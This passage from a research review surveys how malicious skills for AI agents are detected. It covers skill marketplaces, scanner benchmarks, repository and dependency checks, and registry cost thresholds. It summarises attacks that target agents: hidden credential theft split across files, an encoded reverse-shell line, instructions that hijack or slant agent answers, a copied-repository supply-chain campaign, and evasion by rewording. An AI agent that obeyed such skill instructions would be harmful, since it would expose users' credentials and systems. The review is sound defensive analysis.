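Wu and colleagues applied BIV to 49,943 skills collected from ClawHub in early 2026 and found 250,706 mismatches. Slightly more than half were undeclared capabilities, and the rest were unused declarations. The published share of skills with at least one mismatch is 80.0%, but this counts only mismatches that the researchers could group with similar ones. Including the others raises the share to 91.0%, so a registry that rejected every skill with a mismatch would lose most of its skills.

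The researchers next classified the likely cause of 163,754 mismatches, using 15 fixed rules where possible and Claude for the rest. They attribute 81.1% to oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent. The oversight group includes documentation errors (38.2% of all mismatches), leftover template code, and helper functions that the author did not think to mention. It also includes 8,004 mismatches that the classifier could not attribute to either cause.

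Nobody checked these causes against independent labels, and the rules partly determine the result. One rule assigns unused declarations to harmless causes unless an earlier rule applies. This makes sense because promising a feature that doesn't exist rarely helps an attacker, but unused declarations make up about 40% of the mismatches that the researchers grouped. Among undeclared capabilities alone, the hostile share could be as high as 31%.

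Other rules probably exaggerate hostility. One labels a credential combined with outgoing network access as credential theft. BIV does not record where the data goes, so the weather skill would fit this rule even though it sends the key to the service that issued it. Another rule labels any instruction-level capability as an attempt to hijack the agent, which largely explains why 96% of the mismatches in this category have a hostile label.

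BIV's classifier labels 8.8% of skills malicious, compared with 0.3% in ClawHub's own verdicts at the end of May. ClawHub's review surely misses some malicious skills, but BIV's figure is hard to believe without confirmation. The broader finding that most undeclared capabilities are innocent is better supported, because at least two-thirds of them did not get a hostile label and the true share of innocent ones is probably higher.

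The evidence that the capabilities exist is fairly good. Two people independently examined 150 mismatches to see whether the recorded evidence supported the claimed capability. In the 122 cases that both could decide, it did so 87.7% to 97.5% of the time, depending on how one counts their disagreements. This check did not measure how many capabilities BIV missed.

### Turning the comparison into a verdict

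Mismatches are so common that BIV does not flag a skill merely for having one. Claude receives the skill along with the list of capabilities and data flows, and judges whether the skill is malicious. A fixed rule can override a verdict of "safe" if the evidence indicates high risk, for example when code downloads a file and then runs it.

A presentation-editing skill shows why the override can help. Its description declared only file access, but one line in a 38-kilobyte JavaScript file contained an encoded command. Every 30 seconds, the command tried to give an attacker's server control of the user's command line. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both classified the skill as safe, and Sonnet 4.5's output described the decoding as necessary for the skill's main function. The code analysis had found undeclared decoding and code execution on that line, so the override flagged the skill.

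Wu and colleagues compared BIV with Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same skills without the extra evidence or the override:

| Test skills | Malicious / harmless | BIV: recall | BIV: false-positive rate | Claude alone: recall | Claude alone: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From marketplaces | 44 / 410 | 63.6% | 2.4% | 31.8% | 0.5% |
| Generated with the Skill-Inject method | 160 / 42 | 96.9% | 2.4% | 86.3% | 2.4% |
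| Generated with the SkillJect method | 200 / 50 | 96.0% | 0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| All | 404 / 502 | 92.8% | 2.2% | 68.8% | 0.6% |

The overall recall of 92.8% mostly reflects attacks that the researchers generated. BIV found only 28 of 44 real malicious skills, though Claude alone found just 14. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, BIV found 38, so the choice of model may matter as much as the added evidence.

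The experiment does not separate the effects of the evidence and the override, so a registry cannot tell which one helped. It also used few real examples, because most had disappeared from the web. The team recovered 56 of the 157 skills that the earlier study had confirmed as malicious, then excluded 12 because neither running nor reading them revealed malicious behaviour.

### Following an attack across files

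*MalSkills* describes a system of the same name that connects evidence from different files. The paper's opening example is a skill for diagnosing remote-access problems. SKILL.md tells the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files. A configuration file contains the address of an upload server and a command that copies the user's Amazon cloud credentials into the bundle. A JavaScript file sends the bundle to that address.

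The same three files could form a useful support tool if they sent an error log instead of the credentials. A scanner that examined only the JavaScript file would find an ordinary upload. To identify the theft, it has to establish that the bundle the script sends is the one in the configuration file.

The MalSkills system does this in three steps. First, it uses 2,665 code rules and a language model to find sensitive operations, such as reading a file or contacting a server. Second, it builds a graph that links each operation to the data it uses and records where that data goes next. In the example, the graph links the credentials to the bundle and then to the upload. Finally, it uses fixed patterns and a language model to look for malicious sequences in the graph.

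The researchers tested the system on 100 malicious skills from known ClawHub attacks and 100 popular harmless ones. They also tested it with one component removed at a time, and ran Cisco's scanner with the same language model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

| System | Malicious skills flagged (of 100) | Harmless skills flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Full MalSkills | 92 | 5 |
| Without code rules in the first step | 27 | 0 |
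| Without the language model in the first step | 91 | 5 |
| Without fixed patterns in the final step | 92 | 5 |
| Without the language model in the final step | 82 | 49 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 93 | 22 |

On these skills, the rules are essential for finding suspicious operations, and the language model for dismissing harmless ones. The system by Liu and colleagues divides the work similarly. The language model does almost nothing to help find suspicious operations in these skills, perhaps because the known ClawHub attacks contain obvious commands that the rules already cover.

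None of these variants removes the graph, so the experiment does not show how much linking the files helps. Cisco's scanner, which builds no such graph, caught one more malicious skill than MalSkills but also flagged 17 more harmless ones. MalSkills' results also depended heavily on the language model. With four other models, it caught 70 to 95 of the malicious skills and flagged 5 to 24 of the harmless ones.

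The false-alarm rate was much lower in the researchers' scan of seven registries. Reviewers rejected 220 flags, equal to about 0.15% of the 150,108 skills. A 5% rate would have produced roughly 7,500 false alarms. Popular skills may be harder to judge because more of them install software and connect to outside services.

### Ready-made scanners on MalSkillBench

Guo and colleagues ran a broader comparison of 12 configurations, five of which are shown in the table. The last three columns match the published totals only if they cover the generated skills and exclude those from the wild.

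| Scanner | Recall | Harmless skills flagged | Recall: attacks in code | Recall: attacks in instructions | Recall: mixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% |
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 384 (9.6%) | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% |
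| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) | – | – | – |

Adding a language model raised the recall of Cisco's scanner from 35.6% to 92.7% but nearly quadrupled its false alarms. The recall of Sentry's scanner rose more, from 28.7% to 98.4%, while its false alarms rose from 548 to 937. None of the 12 configurations combined high recall with a low false-positive rate.

VirusTotal's four false alarms probably understate how often it flags harmless skills. The harmless skills in the test had all passed ClawHub's security screening, which uses VirusTotal's results, so skills that VirusTotal would have flagged were less likely to be included.

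Most scanners did worse when an attack was only in the instructions. AI-Infra-Guard caught nearly every attack in code but missed a quarter of those in instructions. It caught 35.8% of skills that slanted or falsified the agent's answers, and Cisco's scanner caught 32.1% even with a language model. The same sentence can be acceptable in one skill and deceptive in another, as with the supplier recommendation discussed earlier.

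In Guo and colleagues' detailed results, the strongest scanner, Sentry's, found 97.6% of these attacks and more than 91% of each type of malicious behaviour. Its weakness was that it flagged 937 harmless skills. These results do not support their summary, which says that the strongest scanner also "collapses" on these attacks.

The scanners used different language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their designs. Sentry's scanner used Claude Haiku 4.5, while Cisco's and AI-Infra-Guard used GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers also used GPT-5.4-mini to decide which generated attacks to accept into the benchmark. If that choice favoured any scanners, it should have favoured the two that used the same model, so it doesn't explain Sentry's lead.

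### Tools made for packages or prompts

A registry might hope to reuse older security tools, since skills combine code with instructions to a language model. Guo and colleagues tested five tools that look for malicious software packages and six that defend against prompt injection or unsafe prompts. Each tended to flag almost everything or very little:

| Tool | Original purpose | Recall | Harmless skills flagged (of 4,000) |
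|---|---|---|---|
| OSSGadget | Examining software packages | 97.3% | 3,587 |
| Bandit4Mal | Finding malicious Python packages | 36.2% | 242 |
| GuardDog | Finding malicious packages | 15.4% | 49 |
| DataSentinel | Detecting prompt injection | 99.7% | 3,979 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Detecting prompt attacks | 26.2% | 1,255 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Detecting unsafe prompts and answers | 12.9% | 6 |

Prompt Guard 2 did worse than chance, flagging 26.2% of malicious skills and 31.4% of harmless ones. Combining one tool of each kind did not help much. When a skill counted as malicious if either tool flagged it, the pairs that caught nearly every attack usually flagged most harmless skills too. When both tools had to flag it, some pairs raised no false alarms but caught 5% of attacks or fewer.

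Guo and colleagues attribute this to the tools' design, since each tool examines only half of the problem and does not check whether a skill's contents fit its advertised task. This explanation is reasonable, but the tools also ran with their standard settings on inputs they were not built for. The prompt-injection tools received SKILL.md and all the scripts as one long text. Different thresholds or training on skills might improve some of the tools, so the results are stronger evidence against using them unchanged than against their methods.

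The tools added little even when combined with AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner made for skills. The best combination raised the scanner's F1 from 0.856 to 0.859.

### Why the same scanner can score 93% or 3%

Wang and colleagues report much worse results for ready-made scanners on MaliciousSkillBench. On its unseen-source test, Cisco's scanner caught 2.5% of malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of harmless ones. SkillSpector caught none of 839 malicious skills and flagged 0.6% of harmless ones. SkillFortify caught 25.3% of malicious skills but also flagged 49.9% of harmless ones.

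Cisco's scanner appears in four of the studies in this section, and its results depend heavily on how the researchers used it:

| Test | How researchers ran Cisco's scanner | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkills, 200 skills | Whole packages, with GPT-5.3-Codex | 93% | 22% |
| MalSkillBench | Whole packages, with GPT-5.4-mini | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| MalSkillBench | Whole packages, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
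| BIV, 906 skills | Behaviour analysis only | 34.7% | 18.1% |
| MaliciousSkillBench, all skills | SKILL.md only, no language model, severe findings only | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| MaliciousSkillBench, unseen sources | SKILL.md only, no language model, severe findings only | 2.5% | 1.1% |

The most obvious difference is that Wang and colleagues gave every scanner only a SKILL.md file, so that they could compare the scanners with their word-counting classifiers. Without a skill's scripts, a scanner cannot run taint analysis on them or compare them with the description.

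The language model was also off, and only serious findings counted. For Cisco's scanner, these were findings of high or critical severity, and for SkillSpector, a recommendation not to install the skill. Across the whole benchmark, including medium-severity findings raised the recall of Cisco's scanner from 6.4% to 12.7%. A lower threshold for SkillSpector raised its recall from 3.3% to 15.1% and its false-positive rate from 0.2% to 4.2%. The strict settings therefore explain some of the low recall, but far from all of it.

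Differences between the test skills cannot explain the rest. Nearly half of the malicious skills in MaliciousSkillBench come from MalSkillBench, where Cisco's rules caught 35.6% when they had access to the whole package. If the rules had caught the same share of those skills and missed all the others, recall on the full benchmark would still have been about 16%. The missing scripts are probably a major reason recall was lower than that.

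Results may also depend on software versions. Guo and colleagues used the latest releases available when they finalized their benchmark. Wang and colleagues ran a particular version of Cisco's scanner with an older copy of one of the libraries it needs, and caution that their results may not apply to other installations.

The language-model review in NVIDIA's SkillSpector is optional, according to its documentation. Wang and colleagues tested only the static analysis, on one file from each skill, and in this restricted configuration the scanner's recall on unseen sources was zero. On ClawHub, where SkillSpector analyses the package and less severe warnings also count, it flagged about half of all skills. A registry that runs the full scanner should expect more detections than in Wang and colleagues' test, and many more false alarms.

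## Evidence outside the uploaded package

The classifiers and scanners described so far assess a skill from the files in its package. Those files may not show why the skill needs a password or a network connection, so a harmless skill can look suspicious. These tools can also miss danger that comes from software the skill installs or from a change its author makes later.

*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) reports false alarms like the one on the weather skill in the previous section. When the maintainers of a library of skills for research agents scanned it on 27 July, three of the scanner's rules repeatedly flagged skills for reading their own API key and calling their own service. But a rule's name is not enough to dismiss a finding, because a fourth rule with "exfiltration" in its name flagged a real problem, which the maintainers fixed.

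### How many skills the marketplaces flag

In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues collected 238,180 distinct skills in early 2026 from GitHub and three marketplaces (ClawHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory). They compared the marketplaces' scan reports and ran two tools themselves, Cisco's scanner and an analyser based on GPT-5.3.

| Marketplace | Skills flagged in its own reports | Rates for its individual scanners | Cisco's scanner | GPT-5.3 analyser |
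|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 46.8% | 36.2% and 41.9% | 16.7% | 38.8% |
| Skills.sh | 23.0% | 3.8% to 13.8% | 14.0% | 27.3% |
| SkillsDirectory | 6.0% | – | – | – |

Cisco's scanner flagged similar shares of skills on ClawHub and Skills.sh, so much of the gap between the marketplaces' own flagging rates probably arises because they use different scanners. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference between their skills, since the GPT-5.3 analyser flagged more skills on ClawHub than on Skills.sh.

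*Context Matters* treats these rates as shares of skills classified as malicious, but many of the flags probably marked skills only as suspicious. When Xiong and Zhang examined ClawHub in June, its language-model scanner had labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious. VirusTotal had labelled 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious. Among the skills that all three of ClawHub's scanners had covered, 39% were flagged by at least one scanner.

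Warnings remained common later in the year. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* found that AI-Infra-Guard reported a high-risk problem in 28.0% of the ClawHub skills it had audited and a problem of at least low severity in 55.2%. For SkillSpector, the share with a problem of at least low severity was 91.4%.

### Comparing a flagged skill with its repository

Many skills belong to a larger software project in a GitHub repository, which holds the project's code, documentation and history. Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether flagged skills still looked suspicious when considered with the rest of their project. They selected skills that the GPT-5.3 analyser flagged and Cisco's scanner rated high or critical. One skill can appear in several repositories, so they counted each pairing of a skill with a repository separately. They randomly sampled 3,000 of the 8,153 flagged pairs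 and were able to download the repositories for 2,887.

Each pair received two scores. The codebase score measures how well the skill's described function agrees with the repository's documentation and code. The metadata score measures the repository's maturity, based on its size, age, recent activity, stars, forks and reported issues. The researchers combined them as follows:

context score = 0.7 × codebase score + 0.3 × metadata score

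The average codebase score was 65.2 and the average metadata score was 42.9, which gives an average context score of 58.5. Maturity scores were low partly because skills are new. Of the 1,431 repositories, 73.0% were between two weeks and four months old, and 43.4% had no stars.

| Context score | Pairs | Share | Researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 121 | 4.2% | Weak support from the repository |
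| 40 to below 60 | 1,373 | 47.6% | Moderate support |
| 60 or more | 1,393 | 48.3% | Strong support |

Only 15 of the 2,887 pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious. In these, the skill matched the code, but the repository looked suspicious and was not a security tool. Holzbauer and colleagues conclude that scanners can greatly overestimate maliciousness when they ignore context.

That conclusion is plausible, but 0.52% is a share of pairs that two tools had already flagged, not the share of all skills that are malicious. The researchers did not examine the repositories of skills that only one tool or neither had flagged. The context score also isolates the 15 pairs poorly. Their average score was 48.4, in the middle of the table, so a registry that used a cut-off to find them would probably have to review hundreds of others.

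For the manual validation, two researchers independently checked a random sample of 20 repositories. Two repositories had disappeared, and both researchers judged the other 18 benign. This is reassuring, but the sample was small. If 15% of the repositories were suspicious, a sample of 18 would still contain none about one time in twenty. Because the researchers found no suspicious repository, their check also could not show whether the method recognises one. The two researchers agreed on a repository's maturity in only 5 of the 18 cases.

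Part of the drop to 0.52% may come from asking a better question the second time rather than from the repository. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* found that scanners often flag credential access without considering whether the skill's legitimate purpose requires it. That purpose is usually stated in the package. When the researchers rewrote one detector's prompts to address such errors, its average F1 rose in eight of nine test settings. A registry could probably clear some flagged skills by rewriting its prompts in this way, without opening a repository.

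### What a matching repository proves

A match shows that the skill and the project are consistent, but an attacker can supply both, so it doesn't establish that either is trustworthy. An unchanged skill can also score differently depending on the repository it is in. Among the 354 skills that appeared in more than one repository, the median gap between a skill's highest and lowest codebase scores was 15 points, and a tenth had gaps of about 34 points or more.

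The July 2026 campaign on Skills.sh is a severe test of the method, because the attacker copied an entire legitimate project. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs what happened:

| Date | Event | What a check of the skill's files could find |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker copies the repository of the AI tool Paperclip under a similar name | – |
| 5 July | The copied skills first show installs on Skills.sh | Nothing, since the files are unchanged |
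| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the repository | Nothing |
| 11 July | The attacker adds harmful instructions to the skills | The harmful instructions |
| 2 August | Skills.sh and GitHub remove the skills and repositories | – |

The copied skills would have matched the copied code very well. If their codebase score had been 77.2, the average for pairs with strong support, their context score would have been at least 0.7 × 77.2 = 54, even with a maturity score of zero for the new repository. They would not have been among the 4.2% of pairs in the study that scored below 40.

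Reading the repository might still have helped, because it contained malicious code from 6 July, five days before the skills did. A reviewer who searched for older copies of the same files would also have found the real Paperclip project and had reason to ask why someone else was publishing its skills.

The harmful instructions stayed up for three weeks, but when the same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI, others discovered one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The campaign's 1.7 million downloads are total installs, not unique users, and Zenity Labs does not know how many people the attack affected.

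Many skills have no repository to compare them with. Holzbauer and colleagues left out all ClawHub skills for this reason, so they did not test their method on the marketplace with the highest flag rate. They also left out skills in a repository's top folder, which often have no larger project around them. The lack of a project is weak evidence of an author's intentions, but without one a registry needs some other way to clear these skills.

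### Dependencies

Skills can rely on other skills, on software packages and on online services. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, measured how common this is among 1,434,046 skills from the SkillsMP marketplace. Only 1.40% had a header field that could list dependencies, yet 36.60% had at least one direct dependency:

- 22.25% used an outside service.
- 15.48% used a software package.
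- 8.92% used another skill.

The researchers' program looks for dependencies in a skill's header, instructions and scripts and then follows each skill or package to its own dependencies. On 500 skills that two people had labelled, its F1 was 0.95 for direct dependencies.

Following a skill's dependencies can reveal packages that the skill itself doesn't list. In the most extreme case, a skill called windows-95-web-designer lists three other skills and no packages, but those skills and their dependencies bring in 1,754 packages. The median ratio of indirect to direct dependencies was only 0.5.

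Jia and colleagues also searched for warning signs, such as instructions to download and run a program. They found such instructions in 6,097 skills or their dependencies, and in 3,888 of these cases (64%) the instructions were only in a dependency. Publicly reported malicious skills, which they found in the same way, affected 194 skills, 26 of them only through a dependency.

The numbers are small for a collection of 1.43 million, and most of the warning signs come from text patterns that may be harmless. Of the 194 known malicious skills, 168 contained evidence that a reviewer could have found by reading only the skill itself. Even a perfect reading of the package would not have been enough to identify the other 26.

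Identifying the right dependency is also difficult. Nearly 59% of the skills shared a name with at least one other, and almost all of the shared names belonged to skills with different contents. When a skill refers to another only by name, a scanner and a user's agent may therefore find different skills.

If a skill's instructions tell the agent to install a software package without specifying a version, the agent installs whichever version is available that day. An attacker who compromises a popular package can then reach the skill's users without changing the skill. Jia and colleagues recommend that skills list their dependencies in a standard form and record the exact version and source of each. Installation tools could then warn users about a dependency that becomes unsafe.

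### Skills that are risky only together

Two skills that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together, which a review of only one package cannot account for. For example, one skill might save private meeting notes to a shared folder, and another might publish everything in that folder. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) uses a test set with 668 risky groups of skills. The test set is adapted from a benchmark in which researchers ran individually benign skills together and recorded whether they caused harm.

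A registry could not realistically test every combination of skills, since the 67,453 in ClawHub's May snapshot form about 2.3 billion pairs. Checking is much easier for agent software when a user installs a skill, because it only has to compare the new skill with those already on the machine.

Even then, false alarms are likely. The scan in *Scientific Agent Skills* produced 449 findings about groups of skills. Most came from a rule that flagged skills merely because their trigger conditions complemented each other, and one finding treated nearly every skill that reads data as part of a possible chain for passing that data on.

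### Listings that lead to someone else's files

ClawHub hosts the skills it lists. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory's command-line tool instead fetch skills from GitHub, so what users receive can change without a new upload to the marketplace. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 21,800 skills in the marketplaces' indexes were no longer at their listed locations.

An abandoned repository address can be dangerous if a stranger can claim it and publish different files there. The researchers found 121 skills whose listings led to seven repositories open to this kind of takeover. Skills.sh listed 77 of the skills and SkillsDirectory listed 44. Most had few users. Those on Skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, though one had 2,032.

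These were opportunities for an attack, and none is known to have been used. The researchers reserved the abandoned account names to keep others from taking them and advised the marketplaces to distribute the files themselves. The true number may be higher, because the researchers checked only repositories with at least five stars.

### What a registry can gather, and when

Some of this evidence is available when an author submits a skill, but it varies in how hard it is to collect and how easily an attacker can fake it.

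| Evidence | Available at upload? | Work required | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's explanation | Yes | Very little | An attacker can invent one |
| Repository's code and documentation | If the skill has a repository | Download the project and compare it with the skill | An attacker can copy a real project |
| Repository's age and activity | If the skill has a repository | A few automated queries | Honest new projects look immature |
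| Direct dependencies | Yes | Search the header, instructions and scripts | Few skills list them formally |
| Indirect dependencies | Yes, as they are that day | Follow every link, sometimes to over 1,000 packages | They can change later |
| Other skills on the user's machine | No | Compare them at installation | Most combinations are probably harmless |
| Stars and comments | No | Very little | 78% of ClawHub listings had neither in June |

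Some researchers ran skills to confirm their labels. This is also possible at upload but takes more work. ClawHub's audit already considers context from the publisher, according to OpenClaw's documentation. For repository checks, Holzbauer and colleagues suggest reusing earlier results and prioritizing new or widely installed skills.

### Why new versions need new checks

A verdict applies to the files the registry checked, and those files often change. In June, 41.3% of ClawHub's listings had more than one version. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traced 84,200 GitHub skills through 750,898 recorded changes, about nine per skill. It included only skills with more than three recorded changes, so the average for all skills is probably lower.

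A week or less passed between consecutive changes in 83.1% of cases. The attacker on Skills.sh altered the copied skills six days after they first appeared there, so the timing would not have stood out.

Skill authors' accounts of their changes are weak evidence too. The same study examined 876 changes that were meant to improve security, scanning each skill before and after. With Cisco's scanner, the number of serious findings fell after 15.2% of the changes, stayed the same after 72.3% and rose after 12.5%. Snyk's scanner gave similar results. Some of the changes may have fixed problems that the scanners cannot detect, but a registry should not skip a check just because the author calls an update a security fix.

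A registry can save work by skipping packages whose hashes have not changed. In February, OpenClaw announced that ClawHub would also rescan every active skill daily. Rescanning an unchanged package is useful when the scanner can recognise new malware, but it reveals a change in an outside dependency only if the scanner also examines that dependency. A marketplace that only links to GitHub must look for new versions itself, because authors do not have to submit them.

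New checks do not automatically protect people who already have a copy. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) reports that 53% of the skills people adopted received no updates afterwards. A copy that isn't updated is safe from malicious updates, but it also misses security fixes. After the July campaign, TechRadar reported that the skills were still on users' machines after being removed from the registry, and users had to delete them by hand.

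## Error rates, thresholds and what a flag should trigger

A registry that checks every new skill and every update will raise many false alarms even with a good detector, because most of what it checks is harmless. How much this matters depends on what a flag triggers. A false alarm that takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time is a much smaller problem than one that removes a useful skill.

### From error rates to precision

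Precision depends on the detector's recall *r*, its false-positive rate *f*, and the base rate *b*, which is the share of uploads that are risky. The detector correctly flags a share *b* × *r* of all uploads and wrongly flags a share (1 − *b*) × *f*, so:

precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

A flag multiplies the odds that a skill is risky by *r* / *f*, the recall divided by the false-positive rate. Hu and colleagues' logistic regression had a recall of 72.5% and a false-positive rate of about 27%, so a flag multiplies the odds by only 2.7. On their balanced test, the odds rise from 1:1 to 2.7:1, which gives a precision of about 73%.

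Hu and colleagues also found that more than 30% of the ClawHub skills they collected were labeled suspicious or malicious. The same classifier's precision would be 53% at a base rate of 30%, but under 3% at a base rate of 1%, which is closer to the share of malicious skills in a registry. The second estimate assumes the classifier catches malicious skills as often as suspicious ones, which the experiment did not test.

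The table gives precision at four base rates. The figures for every detector except logistic regression come from *SkillScreen*'s test on unseen attack families.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | 50% risky | 10% risky | 5% risky | 1% risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on ClawHub | 72.5% | 27.2% | 73% | 23% | 12% | 2.6% |
| Word SVM | 94.6% | 8.9% | 91% | 54% | 36% | 9.6% |
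| SkillScreen, default threshold | 95.6% | 3.3% | 97% | 76% | 60% | 23% |
| SkillScreen, threshold for 99% recall | 98.9% | 21.4% | 82% | 34% | 20% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.1% | 0.7% | 99% | 92% | 85% | 52% |

The share of malicious skills may be below 1%. Only 0.3% of the skills in ClawHub's May snapshot had a malicious verdict, and at that rate SkillScreen's precision at 99% recall would be about 1.4%. Precision also drops when the harmless skills are unfamiliar. If 1% of skills are malicious, SkillScreen's precision at the default threshold falls from 23% on unseen families to 2.7% on unseen sources.

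### One day at a registry

ClawHub grew by roughly 550 skills a day between mid-March and the end of May 2026. Suppose a registry uses SkillScreen to check 500 uploads in a day, five of which are malicious. The numbers below are averages over many such days.

| Setting | Malicious skills flagged (of 5) | Harmless skills flagged (of 495) | Total flags | One malicious skill missed every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
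| Default threshold, familiar sources | 4.8 | 16 | 21 | 4 to 5 days |
| 99% recall, familiar sources | 5 | 104 | 109 | 20 days |
| 99% recall, unfamiliar sources | 5 | 277–317 | 282–322 | 20 days |

If each review took ten minutes, 109 flags would take about 18 hours a day to review. On unfamiliar sources, where the false-positive rate is 56% to 64%, reviews would take 47 to 54 hours a day, and reviewers would still find only five malicious skills.

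Those reviewers would also make mistakes. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security alerts, estimates that experienced analysts recognise 85–90% of real attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. If skill reviewers did equally well on the 109 flags, they would miss a malicious skill every day or two and reject 21 to 31 harmless ones a day. These numbers are only a rough guide, because reviewing a skill is a different task from investigating an alert, but they suggest that reviewers' errors could easily outnumber the detector's misses.

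Attackers can also lower the detector's recall. In one *SkillScreen* experiment, moving the commands in 200 malicious skills from SKILL.md to a script and rewriting the remaining text in neutral language reduced recall at the high-recall threshold from 99.8% to 87.0%. If every attacker did this, the registry would miss about two malicious skills every three days and would still have as many false alarms to review.

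Giving the detector the whole package could help with both problems. A version of SkillScreen that also reads supporting files caught 99.0% of malicious packages and flagged 0.33% of harmless ones. At that rate, the registry would have fewer than two false alarms a day. But the training data and test packages all came from SkillTrustBench, so the result does not show how the detector would handle packages from other sources.

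### The cost rule

A registry can choose a threshold by comparing the cost of a false alarm, C_FP, with the cost of a miss, C_FN. If a skill has probability *p* of being harmful, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP and passing it has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when:

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a flag sends a skill to a reviewer, and missing a harmful skill is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary review, the registry should flag every skill with more than a 1% probability of being harmful. If a flag instead blocks the skill automatically, and blocking a harmless skill is a third as bad as missing a harmful one, the threshold is 25%.

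That 25% threshold applies only if the alternative to blocking is letting the skill through. If the registry can also send the skill to a reviewer, it should block automatically only when the expected cost of doing so is lower than the cost of a review. With the same costs, a wrongful block costs as much as 33 reviews, so the chance that the skill is harmless must be below 1 in 33. If reviewers were always right, the registry should review skills whose probability of being harmful is between 1% and 97% and automatically block only those above 97%.

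### Turning a score into a probability

The cost rule works only if the detector's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of skills scored 0.2 are harmful, and likewise for other scores. A detector can rank skills well without being calibrated.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. About 77% of SkillScreen's training skills were malicious, so even a well-calibrated score from that data is much too high for a registry where 1% are. The correction is:

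odds in the registry = odds from the score × (base-rate odds in the registry / base-rate odds in training)

The base-rate odds that a skill is risky are 1 to 99 in the registry and about 3.3 to 1 in the training data, so the correction divides the odds implied by a score by about 330. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to a probability of 0.3%, and a score of 0.99 to about 23%. A skill would need a score of 0.77 to reach the 1% threshold for a review.

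This correction assumes that the registry has the same kinds of malicious and harmless skills as the training data, only in different proportions. That assumption fails on unseen sources. *SkillScreen* measures calibration by sorting skills into ten groups by score and comparing each group's average score with its share of malicious skills. After an adjustment based on validation data, the average gap was 1 to 2 percentage points on unseen families but 14 to 16 points on unseen sources, which is too large for a 1% threshold to mean much.

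A registry could check calibration by reviewing a random sample of its uploads, including some that the detector passed. A sample of 1,000 would give a good estimate of the false-positive rate. But if 1% of uploads are malicious, the sample would contain only about ten malicious skills, too few to measure recall precisely.

### How accuracy, F1 and AUROC can mislead

Common summary measures don't account for how much a miss matters relative to a false alarm, so they can rank the wrong detector higher. The table applies the error rates from the unseen-family test to 10,000 uploads, 100 of them malicious. The last row counts each miss as 99 false alarms.

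| | SkillScreen, default | SkillScreen, 99% recall | GPT-5.5 | No flags at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills missed | 4 | 1 | 28 | 100 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 327 | 2,119 | 66 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 96.7% | 78.8% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| F1 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Total cost, in false alarms | 763 | 2,228 | 2,828 | 9,900 |

A detector that never flags anything has higher accuracy than SkillScreen, but its errors do by far the most harm of any option. GPT-5.5 has a higher F1 score than SkillScreen at its default threshold, but its errors do nearly four times as much harm. SkillScreen at that threshold does less harm than GPT-5.5 whenever a miss is more than about 11 times as harmful as a false alarm. The 99% recall setting is worth its extra flags only if a miss is more than about 540 times as harmful.

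F1 also changes with the base rate. On the benchmark's own mix of skills, SkillScreen scores 0.97 and GPT-5.5 scores 0.84, which reverses the ranking in the table. Hou and Yang report a variant called F2 for SkillSieve, which counts a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. F2 is an improvement if misses do more harm than false alarms, but for a registry, a miss may be much more than four times as bad.

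AUROC has a different weakness. It averages over thresholds that a registry would never use. On unseen sources, GPT-5.5 with eight examples has a higher AUROC than SkillScreen but flags many more harmless skills at 99% recall, so a registry that needs very high recall would do better with SkillScreen.

### Block, warn, review or ask

The same flag can lead to several actions, and each has its own costs:

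| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Weakness against a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Block the skill | Users lose a useful tool and its author has to appeal | The attacker can change the skill and upload it again |
| Warn users | Users avoid a harmless skill or learn to ignore warnings | Some users install it anyway |
| Queue it for review | A reviewer's time, and a delay if the skill is on hold | Users remain exposed if the skill stays available |
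| Ask for documentation | The author's time | The attacker can invent an explanation |

Automatic blocking needs the strongest evidence, such as a match with known malware. *SkillGate* (2026), which presents a malware detector for coding agents, separately measures a "block-grade" false-positive rate, the share of harmless files rated high or critical in severity. Those ratings could lead to an automatic block. Two other tools in its comparison flagged 17.4% and 50.4% of 1,500 harmless files, often at those severities. A registry could tolerate many more false alarms among low-severity warnings than among blocks.

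Warnings take the registry almost no effort, but they lose their value if they are too common. ClawHub has 37.8% of its skills labelled suspicious, so a random selection of ten would include almost four with that label on average. Koc and colleagues cite earlier research in which software engineers routinely ignored or suppressed warnings from security tools.

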